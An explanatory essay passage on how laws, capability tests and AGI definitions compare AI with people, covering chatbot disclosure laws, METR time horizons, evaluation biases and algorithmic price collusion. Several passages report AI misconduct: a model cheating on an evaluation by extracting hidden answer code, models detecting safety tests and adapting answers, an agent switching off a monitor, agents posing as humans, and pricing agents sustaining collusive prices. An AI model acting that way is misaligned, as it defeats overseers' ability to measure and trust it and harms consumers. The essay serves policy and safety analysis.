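A compute threshold would miss some systems that people confide in or cannot reliably tell from a human. Meta trained LLaMa 3.1 with roughly 4 × 10^25 operations, less than half of SB 53's threshold for a frontier model, yet people in the San Diego experiment could not reliably tell it from a human. ELIZA needed no training, and some of its users in the 1960s confided in it. A definition based on dangerous capabilities would do better only if it listed the ability to pass for a person, which would again make the definition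 depend on a comparison with humans.

However, the comparison suits deception better than attachment. Telling users that a chatbot is artificial corrects a false belief, but many people who grow attached to a companion already know that it is a program. SB 243's notice does little for them, though its other duties may help. The Chinese trigger suits attachment better because it applies to the emotional relationship whether or not the user mistakes the chatbot for a person. But it relies on judgements about dependence that a company can make only by watching its users closely, which reduces their privacy.

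### Harms without a mistaken identity

These laws would do little about a purchasing agent that misreads a discount and spends an office's yearly budget, and nothing about a DNA model such as Evo 2 or an agent that secretly copies passwords from a server. Removing the human comparison might extend the laws to some of these systems, but telling victims that the system is artificial would not help them. Legislatures need other rules for such harms and should not assume that a law on chatbots has already dealt with AI agents.

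Some gaps are closer to the laws' own purpose. A chatbot that says it is artificial can still lie about a product or flatter a user into a bad decision. SB 1001 doesn't apply once the chatbot has made that disclosure, so the victim would have to rely on ordinary consumer law. The Chinese measures do forbid companion services from psychologically manipulating users into unreasonable decisions, but they probably wouldn't cover a sales bot that doesn't engage users emotionally.

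Disclosure also works one conversation at a time. Suppose a campaign runs a thousand accounts and labels them all as bots. A voter who hears the same rumour from thirty of them knows that each is a machine, but not that one operator runs all thirty. People can organise whispering campaigns too, but a thousand people can't share everything they learn about a voter's fears the way copies of one bot can. A law based on whether an account seems human doesn't address how many accounts are working together.

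An agent may also pose as a person without being told to. For example, the purchasing agent might gain an email account and sign its messages "Tom from the purchasing department" to get a better price. SB 1001 applies only if the person using the bot intends to mislead, and the office manager did not. Article 50 doesn't require intent, so the agent's provider could be in breach if it built the agent to correspond with people and didn't make sure they would know it was an AI.

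## Capability tests and AGI definitions that measure AI against people

Interrogators in a Turing test judge whether a machine seems human. Most current AI tests measure how well a system performs and use people only for comparison. Because these tests measure results, they can detect a dangerous ability in a machine that works nothing like a person. They work poorly for tasks that no person does and for work shared among many copies of a system. A score averaged over human abilities can also hide a dangerous ability.

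### Measuring tasks in human working time

The time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, is perhaps the best-known of these measures. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, asks them to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person took two hours and another eight, the geometric mean would be four hours. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers.

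METR then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as a logistic function of the logarithm of human time:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × log2(h / t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and k is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon.

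Suppose an agent has a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 4-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −1.2 and p is 1 / (1 + 0.30), or about 77%. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

| Time a person needs | Distance from the horizon | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 doublings shorter | 92% |
| 4 hours | 2 doublings shorter | 77% |
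| 16 hours | None | 50% |
| 64 hours | 2 doublings longer | 23% |

A user who needs more reliable work has to give the agent much shorter tasks. This agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about three and a quarter hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of less than five minutes. METR publishes 80% horizons but not 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

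The horizon measures task difficulty, and an agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. An agent also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task whose length matches its horizon. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

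### The latest estimate

METR's latest update came out in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present results for public models and warn in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

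The growth rate is more certain than the horizon itself. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take people eight hours or more. METR (2026) had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. The November update added tasks that would take people far longer.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For an estimate of 40 hours, that is a range of about 17 to 92 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves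 out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The formula also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that it fails for short tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take two minutes. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

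Cheating also complicates these measurements. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Counting this as a failure makes sense when measuring programming skill. But a security official would want to know that the model could get at files its testers had tried to hide, and the time horizon leaves that out if the attempt is scored as a failure.

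A long time horizon on software tasks is also weak evidence about how AI would do at other work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its tasks come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of a particular workplace, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire. The November update added some tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did badly on them. METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

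### Work with no human time

To place a task on this scale, METR needs a person who has done it, or at least an expert who can estimate how long it would take. Some tasks that AI does have neither. Nobody writes a complete viral genome letter by letter, as the Evo models did for the phage study, so there is no human completion time to measure. A biologist could estimate how long a laboratory would need to breed a similar virus from natural ones, but that is a different task.

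We learn very little from how long other tasks take people. Comparing one face with a billion photographs would take a person more than 300 years at ten seconds each. METR requires each task to be a coherent piece of work that can't easily be split up, so it treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same rule, the face search is a ten-second task, not a 300-year one.

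The rule makes sense for testing whether an agent can keep track of long, connected work, such as repairing a program in which each fix reveals another fault. But it leaves out the danger that comes from quantity. Suppose a criminal wants to check a thousand servers for weak passwords, and each takes a person an hour. METR's scale counts this as a one-hour task, even though one person would need about half a year of full-time work to check all the servers. A thousand copies of the agent in the table could do it in an hour or less and would succeed on about 920 of them.

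If the user can tell a success from a failure, copies can also help with a single task, because each one is another attempt. GPT-5's results suggest that enough attempts would have raised its success rate from about half to about two-thirds, by solving the tasks on which it had mixed results. More attempts might not have helped with the tasks it always failed. Copies that divide the work and share what they find, as agents did in the July 2026 attack, could do more than the same number working separately, but testing one agent at a time can't measure the difference.

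The human comparison causes only one of these two gaps. Fithian also used item-response theory, a statistical method that can estimate a task's difficulty from which AI systems solve it. A scale built only this way could include tasks no person has ever done, but it would still miss the thousand copies unless the testers ran them together.

### Novices, researchers and the pace of progress

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds for stronger precautions, and many of these thresholds refer to people. For example, the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included one threshold for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Another applied to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote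 researcher at Anthropic.

The weapons threshold concerns how much the model adds to what a person could already do. One way to measure this is to give some novices the model and others only internet search, then set both groups a harmless task that requires similar skills. If 30% of the novices with the model succeeded, compared with 4% of those without it, the model would have made a large difference. A test without people couldn't measure the danger, which lies in what the novice gains.

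A threshold based on how much a model helps novices doesn't cover every route to the same harm. A model like Evo 2 might help only an experienced virologist, so a framework also needs a threshold for how much a model helps experts. An agent that acts without a human user needs a separate threshold, because there is no novice or expert whose gain can be measured.

The threshold for researchers raises a different problem, because AI can greatly speed up research without being able to replace a single researcher. Suppose AI does half of a team's work in almost no time, and people do the other half at their old pace. The team works twice as fast, but it still needs every researcher for the half that AI can't do.

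The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from more computing power or other resources. Because the threshold compares AI progress with its own past, it applies regardless of how closely the systems resemble a human researcher or how many copies do the work.

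In November 2026, the two kinds of threshold seemed to produce different results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. In the same month, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the company has already crossed it, based on a METR study of Anthropic. According to Newsroom America, the study found that AI might be doubling the company's rate of progress.

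The comparison is inexact because Epoch's tasks come from its own work, which may differ from research at Anthropic, and because METR published its study with heavy redactions that Cotra couldn't read. Even so, a company that waits for a model to match a human researcher could wait too long.

A threshold based on progress has weaknesses too. It requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI, and the company that must act on that estimate also holds most of the evidence. Outsiders can more easily check whether an AI matches a researcher on a fixed set of tasks. The two thresholds would work best together, with precautions taking effect when a developer reaches either one.

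### Averaging ten abilities

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory from more than a century of test results by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well.

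From the theory, Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities, each worth up to ten percentage points. A total of 100% counts as AGI. They published scores for two of OpenAI's models:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
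| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
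| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Newer models have overtaken the ones tested, but GPT-5's uneven scores are still informative. It got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be very strange in a healthy adult. The ten abilities are based on patterns in how people differ, and a machine's abilities may not follow the same patterns.

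The definition is at least hard to manipulate. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing AGI definitions, points out that the list of abilities was fixed in advance, so a developer can't pass by dropping the ones its system lacks. It also notes that the score measures how many areas a system covers and doesn't require the system to transfer its skills to new conditions.

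For safety, the main difficulty is the total. As *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes, it is the arithmetic mean of the ten scores. Imagine a system that has full marks in one dangerous ability and a fifth of the marks in each of the other nine:

(100% + 9 × 20%) / 10 = 28%

This is almost the same as GPT-4's total. A second system that scores 60% on everything has a total of 60%. A law that applied to systems above 50% would cover the second system, which is mediocre at everything, but not the first.

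A well-educated adult's performance earns full marks, so the total would not rise even if the first system became a hundred times better than any person at its one strong ability. Some dangerous skills may hardly affect the total. Hendrycks and colleagues chose to measure basic mental abilities rather than specialised know-how, so breaking into a computer network has no category of its own.

A geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores, could make this worse. It would reduce the first system's total to about 23% and GPT-5's to zero, because GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage. That might be reasonable for measuring generality, since a person who could form no new memories would struggle in most jobs, but the highest score is more useful for assessing danger.

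The definition is meant to measure generality, so none of this refutes it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score could mislead and recommend publishing the whole profile. They also define "Pandemic AI", which could create and produce new pathogens able to cause a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure. They say such systems could arrive before AGI. A legislature that copied their AGI definition into a safety law would be using it for a purpose they never proposed.

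The human comparison causes only part of this gap. Averaging ten abilities would hide a dangerous one even if the abilities were chosen without reference to people. But the ceiling on each score and the choice of abilities do come from the comparison.

### AGI in a contract and a statute

The term AGI has already had legal consequences in business. For years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had achieved it. In October 2025, the companies announced new terms requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI.

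The two companies have also reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. This definition doesn't compare AI with people, and an accountant could check whether it had been met. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Profit is an even worse measure of danger, since a model that can break into power stations may earn its developer nothing. But the contract was meant to divide commercial rights, and a profit figure is at least clear for that purpose.

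Congress used the term "AGI" in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. Section 1535 requires the Department of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior officials. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the committee must write a policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI, "including systems that approach or achieve AGI". It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI and study what rival countries are doing. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027.

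The wording matters less here than it would in a safety law, because the committee can do its work before anyone decides that AGI has arrived. Its tasks also cover advanced AI more broadly, so it can study a powerful hacking agent that is far from general. A human comparison could have more effect on the committee's forecast. The technologies it has to consider include neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modelled on the brain, and applications of cognitive science. These might draw attention towards brain-like machines, but the list also includes AI agents.

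The committee's lack of resources is a greater worry. Basumallik and colleagues note that it has no staff or budget of its own and is required to meet only once every three months. It was due to be set up by 1 April 2026, but three months later the department had published nothing showing that it existed.

Section 1533 of the same act has a gap unrelated to human-likeness. It requires the department to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Systems used only for research and testing are excluded. A powerful cyber agent that a team of twenty used in operations could be exempt because it had too few users.

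### When a failed test hides an ability

Testers who compare AI with people can also miss abilities a system already has. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways this happens.

The first error, which they call auxiliary oversight, is to conclude that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test, when something else caused the failure. For example, a knowledgeable student may fail an exam because of nerves. Similarly, an irrelevant part of a task can make a language model fail, even if people would find that part trivial.

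One example is a dispute about analogies. Researchers gave models puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", and the models did as well as people or better. Other researchers then shuffled the alphabet, and the models' performance fell. They concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. The first group replied that the new version required counting positions in the shuffled alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People could look back at the alphabet on the page.

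Unequal preparation can have the same effect. In one study, people outperformed language models on complicated nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher first gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better.

Underestimating a model in a safety test is dangerous because a criminal doesn't have to accept the tester's conditions. A model might fail a hacking test because it can't count reliably or has too little time to reason. If a user gives it a programming tool and a larger computing budget, it may succeed. Testers should give a model the best tools and instructions that a determined user could provide, even if no human candidate would be allowed them.

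The second bias is mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing an ability because the machine doesn't do the task the way people do. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of addition. A model that had memorised a huge table of sums could not really add, because it would fail on any sum outside the table, but a model that had learned a general method could, even if no person used that method. They judge an ability by whether the method works on new cases. By that standard, a model that reliably finds flaws in unfamiliar programs has a dangerous ability, whether or not it reads code as a programmer would.

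Testers can also make the opposite mistake and see human qualities that aren't there. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of goals that a system's developers don't share, with 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory, and that research on scheming risks doing the same. For example, a model that switches off a monitoring program may be trying to escape supervision, or it may be removing an obstacle to its task. A tester can't tell which from a striking transcript, but could repeat the task with a monitor that doesn't get in the way and see whether the model still switches it off.

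Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng found in 2025 that human-like terms were common in research on language models and becoming more so. They accept that such terms are often useful, but argue that the assumptions behind them can narrow what researchers try. An evaluation designed around a human motive may not test for failures with no human equivalent.

These criticisms are compatible, because a tester can overestimate how much a model resembles people while underestimating its abilities. For safety, missing an ability is usually worse than raising a false alarm, because a false alarm leads to more tests, while a model that wrongly seems harmless may go on sale. But after several false alarms, officials may ignore the next warning.

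### The case for a human yardstick

One answer to these critics is that people need to understand the results. Fithian criticises the mathematics of time horizons but still credits them with expressing AI capabilities in "interpretable units". A minister can picture what it means for an agent to do a week of an expert's work. A difficulty score from item-response theory would be more flexible, but most of the people who have to act on it wouldn't understand it.

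Comparing AI with people also helps a bank or hospital estimate how much easier an attack has become. Criminals have limited time, money and skill, so if an agent can do in an afternoon what used to take an expert a week, far more of them can carry out the attack. As in laws on chatbots that pass for people, the reference to humans describes part of the danger, which a neutral measure would miss.

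Millière and Rathkopf accept that researchers have to start by comparing models with people, since human abilities are the ones they know best, but they object to treating likeness to people as a requirement. Testers can address this objection by keeping the human baseline and adding tests that don't need one. For example, they could count how many working attacks a model finds in a large body of software, or run as many copies together as a well-funded user could afford.

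### Tests that the model recognises

Even a well-designed test gives poor evidence if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. For example, an agent might ask permission before deleting files during a test but delete them without asking when it works for a customer.

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI's newer models can often detect when they are being tested and may then give the answers that evaluators expect. Small inconsistencies, such as unrealistic data or replies from a fake tool, can reveal the test.

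A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. Testers would learn more by comparing how often the model suspects a test during testing and in ordinary use. If it were equally suspicious in both, its behaviour in the test might be a fair sample of its ordinary behaviour. If it were often suspicious in tests but rarely in ordinary use, testers would have seen mostly behaviour that users rarely see.

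People also behave better when someone is watching. A learner may drive carefully for the examiner and then speed on the way home, so licensing authorities also rely on police and speed cameras. OpenAI similarly supplements its fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, and has AI agents search for misbehaviour.

Monitoring may also be getting harder. The monitor is often another AI model that reviews an agent's actions and the reasoning text in which the agent plans them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several features that make this review possible are weakening in the models the institute tests before release.

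Models could still recognise capability tests if the human comparisons were removed, because a test scored against other machines is just as easy to spot. Test awareness affects capability tests less directly than tests of behaviour. But if a model had learned to do worse on dangerous tasks when they looked like tests, its measured time horizon would be too short, and its score might fall below a threshold that its actual abilities had passed.

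## Pricing algorithms and the legal idea of agreement

A program that only sets prices would score close to zero on any test of general ability, but it can still cost consumers money. In simulations, and probably in at least one real market, such programs have kept prices high without being told to cooperate. Economists have measured this harm better than any other harm that doesn't involve human-like intent. It is difficult to address under competition law because the main prohibition on price-fixing requires some form of agreement between rival firms.

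### How a Q-learning program sets prices

Most of the evidence comes from Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that sold similar products and repeatedly set their prices at the same time, each using its own Q-learning program.

Before each decision, a program observes a state, which here is the pair of prices the two firms charged in the previous period. It then takes an action by choosing one of 15 prices, and receives a reward, its firm's profit for that period. With 15 possible prices for each firm, there are 225 states. The program keeps a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells, one for each price in each state. Each cell holds a Q-value, an estimate of the total current and future profit from charging that price in that state.

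After every period, the program revises the one cell it has just used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next state)

The learning rate α sets how far one new result shifts the estimate, and the discount factor δ sets how much future profit counts. In the main simulation, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95.

Suppose both firms charged 1.78 last period and one program now tries 1.62. It wins customers from its rival, and its profit rises from about 0.32 to 0.36. If the cell's old value was 6.40 and the best Q-value in the next state is 6.10, the new value is 0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.36 + 0.95 × 6.10), or about 6.36. Undercutting raised this period's profit, but its estimated value fell because it led to a less profitable state.

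The program sometimes picks a price at random, because if it always chose the price with the highest Q-value, it would never test the others. In the main simulation, the share of prices chosen at random fell from 100% at the start to about 37% after 250,000 periods and less than 2% after a million.

### What the programs learned

Calvano and colleagues measured the result against two benchmarks. The competitive profit is what each firm earns when neither could do better by changing its own price in a single round. The monopoly profit is what each earns when the prices maximise their joint profit. The profit gain, Δ, places the actual profit between them:

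Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means full competition and a Δ of 1 means perfect collusion. The demand formula in the main simulation implies a competitive profit of about 0.223 per period and a monopoly profit of about 0.337. The programs' average Δ of 85% therefore corresponds to a profit of about 0.320:

(0.320 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223) ≈ 0.85

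Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and Δ stayed between 70% and 90%. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. In early laboratory experiments, people who couldn't talk to each other often kept prices high with two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four. But groups in some later experiments did about as well as the programs.

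To find out what held prices up, the team forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54, and both prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. Economists call this response punishment. It made the cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the discounted profits of the program that cut first by 3–4% on average. Programs with no memory of past prices could not punish a cut, and their profits stayed close to competitive levels.

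### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time since 2013, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these reports to study what then happened to margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices.

The team could not see which stations had bought the software, so it looked for sudden changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of its members, describe the method in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team tracked how often each station changed its price and how it responded to rivals, crude oil prices and the weather. It counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly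 in the summer of 2017.

Stations with better managers might be more likely to buy the software and also earn more, which would make the software look more profitable than it was. The team therefore used differences in adoption between brands, assuming that a brand's headquarters decides whether to support the software for reasons unrelated to any one station's manager. With this method, the team estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

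Stations with no local competitor gained nothing from adopting the software. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and then by almost 40%. Better forecasts of demand should have helped stations without competitors too, so the software seems to have weakened competition. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), reported a similar rise, of about 3.2 euro cents a litre. It also found that margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted the software, as one would expect if the programs needed time to learn.

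The study can't show how the software worked. Clark and Ershov point out that nobody outside the industry knows whether competing stations used different programs or the same one. According to Harrington (2024), software from one vendor, a2i Systems, was widely used in Germany. Some of the increase may therefore come from a shared product rather than independent learning, and competition law treats the two differently.

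### Language models as price-setters

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in charge of each firm in much the same simulated market. Each agent saw the last 100 periods of prices along with its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents could not exchange messages and were not told that their competitor was a computer.

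Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first added that the agent should avoid actions that undermine profitability, while the second mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but they were much higher with the first, which brought total profits close to the monopoly level. A manager could easily have written either set without thinking of collusion.

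In their notes, the agents sometimes warned against starting a price war. To see whether such notes affected prices, the team returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Over 3,024 trials, this caused a modest price increase of about 5% of the monopoly markup. Prices also rose above the competitive level with GPT-5.2, a later model.

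### Do the simulations say much about real markets?

Q-learning is slow. With mid-range settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years at five minutes per period. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but much of what a program learns applies only to the partner it trained with. When the team paired programs from different runs, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Language models largely remove the objection about training time, since GPT-4 reached high prices within 300 periods and needed no training for the task.

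The simulated markets are also very simple. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents, while real firms use different models, instructions and data. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, cites studies in which Q-learning programs stopped colluding once they explored enough or moved from training to the market. It also finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

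Some of the results hold under more realistic conditions. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, Δ was 70% when demand varied widely at random, though it fell below 60% when a competitor kept entering and leaving. Fish and colleagues found high prices even when the firms used different algorithms. The evidence from the German stations is the best answer to this objection because it comes from a real market, but it covers only one industry, with unusually transparent prices.

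The most serious dispute is about whether the programs really punish price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the same market, then stopped the learning. Prices were again well above the competitive level, and a one-period price cut was again unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But a forced price rise set off the same drop and recovery as a cut. In about nine pairs out of ten, prices returned to the same resting point whichever of the 225 states they started from.

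Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable response to each partner, allowing for everything the partner would do in return. That response would have earned 17.5% more on average than the program's actual behaviour. The gain was smaller, but still 10.4%, in five pairs trained for longer, until their behaviour had stabilised, as in the original study. On this account, prices stay high because the programs stop experimenting before they find price cuts that would raise their profits. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by mathematical proof.

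Calvano and colleagues' finding of high prices is therefore firmer than their explanation of it. Consumers pay the same whichever explanation is right, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes other economists who argue that the harm comes from the prices, not from the rules or learning methods that produce them. But the explanation matters a great deal to a court, because punishing a rival for cutting its price looks like cartel behavior, while failing to notice a more profitable price looks like a mistake.

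### Why an agreement is hard to find

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and courts applying it have traditionally looked for a "meeting of minds". Article 101 of the EU's main treaty covers agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without necessarily reaching a full agreement. The EU wording is looser but still normally requires some contact between the firms.

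Both legal systems let a firm watch its rivals' prices and respond. If the owners of two petrol stations on the same road each notice that price cuts never last and stop making them, they break neither law. A ban on such responses would be hard to obey, because no sensible owner can ignore a nearby competitor's prices.

Calvano and colleagues observe that competition authorities are lenient towards tacit collusion, meaning coordination without communication, partly because they think human managers can hardly ever achieve it. Clark and Ershov add the practical reason that authorities cannot see the pricing rules in managers' heads, so they look for meetings and messages instead.

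Suppose two petrol companies each train their own Q-learning program and their margins rise by 40%. The companies have had no contact, the programs have exchanged no promises, and the managers may not know why margins rose. The companies have probably broken neither US nor EU law, and Clark and Ershov reach the same conclusion about most countries' competition laws. Judging the programs as if they were people, as some AI incident-reporting laws do, wouldn't help, because two managers who did the same thing would also be within the law.

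Language models leave more evidence, but it is hard to use. A note about avoiding price wars records one agent's private plan and doesn't communicate it to a competitor. The notes also don't reliably show what drives an agent's prices. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models as pricing agents and found that reading their stated reasoning was not enough to detect collusion. The most collusive model's stated reasoning accurately described its cooperative intent, but the model whose reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions also kept prices above the competitive level.

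Rivals that share one vendor's software are easier to prosecute. Suppose ten landlords send their rents and vacancy figures to a company whose program recommends a rent for each flat. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the vendor as the hub and the landlords as the spokes. If the landlords joined because they knew the others would follow the same recommendations, a court could find an agreement among them even if they never met. Contracts, emails and sales brochures may prove what they knew. In 2022 and 2023, tenants and others filed more than 20 lawsuits on this theory against RealPage, which makes rent-setting software. The US Department of Justice and several states later also sued the company (Dolgetta, 2025, *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools*).

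### What the new state laws reach

California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. California's AB 325 took effect in January 2026 and applies to every industry. *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (Division of Petroleum Market Oversight, 2025), a letter from the state's petrol-market regulator to sellers, quotes the main provisions. The law defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method "used by two or more persons" that uses competitor data to influence prices. It prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing someone else to adopt its recommended price.

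The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents. Under the act, software performs a "coordinating function" if it collects prices or similar data from two or more landlords, processes the data and recommends rents or other terms. The act treats a landlord who "knowingly or with reckless disregard" sets rents based on such a recommendation as having made an unlawful agreement.

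| Situation | California, any industry | New York, residential rents |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm trains its own program | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Rivals separately choose the same software | Not covered without a conspiracy or coercion | Covered if the software coordinates and the landlord acts knowingly or recklessly |
| Rivals agree to follow the same software | Covered | Covered on the same conditions |

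California's law changes less than its definition suggests. An early draft would have banned algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025), but legislators dropped that ban. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* argues that the final version may cover only conduct that California's existing antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, already prohibited. *California Legislature Passes AB 325* (2025), a statement from the office of the bill's author, Assemblymember Aguiar-Curry, describes the law even more narrowly, saying that liability applies only when a business is forced to follow the algorithm. The enacted text is broader, because its conspiracy provision doesn't require coercion.

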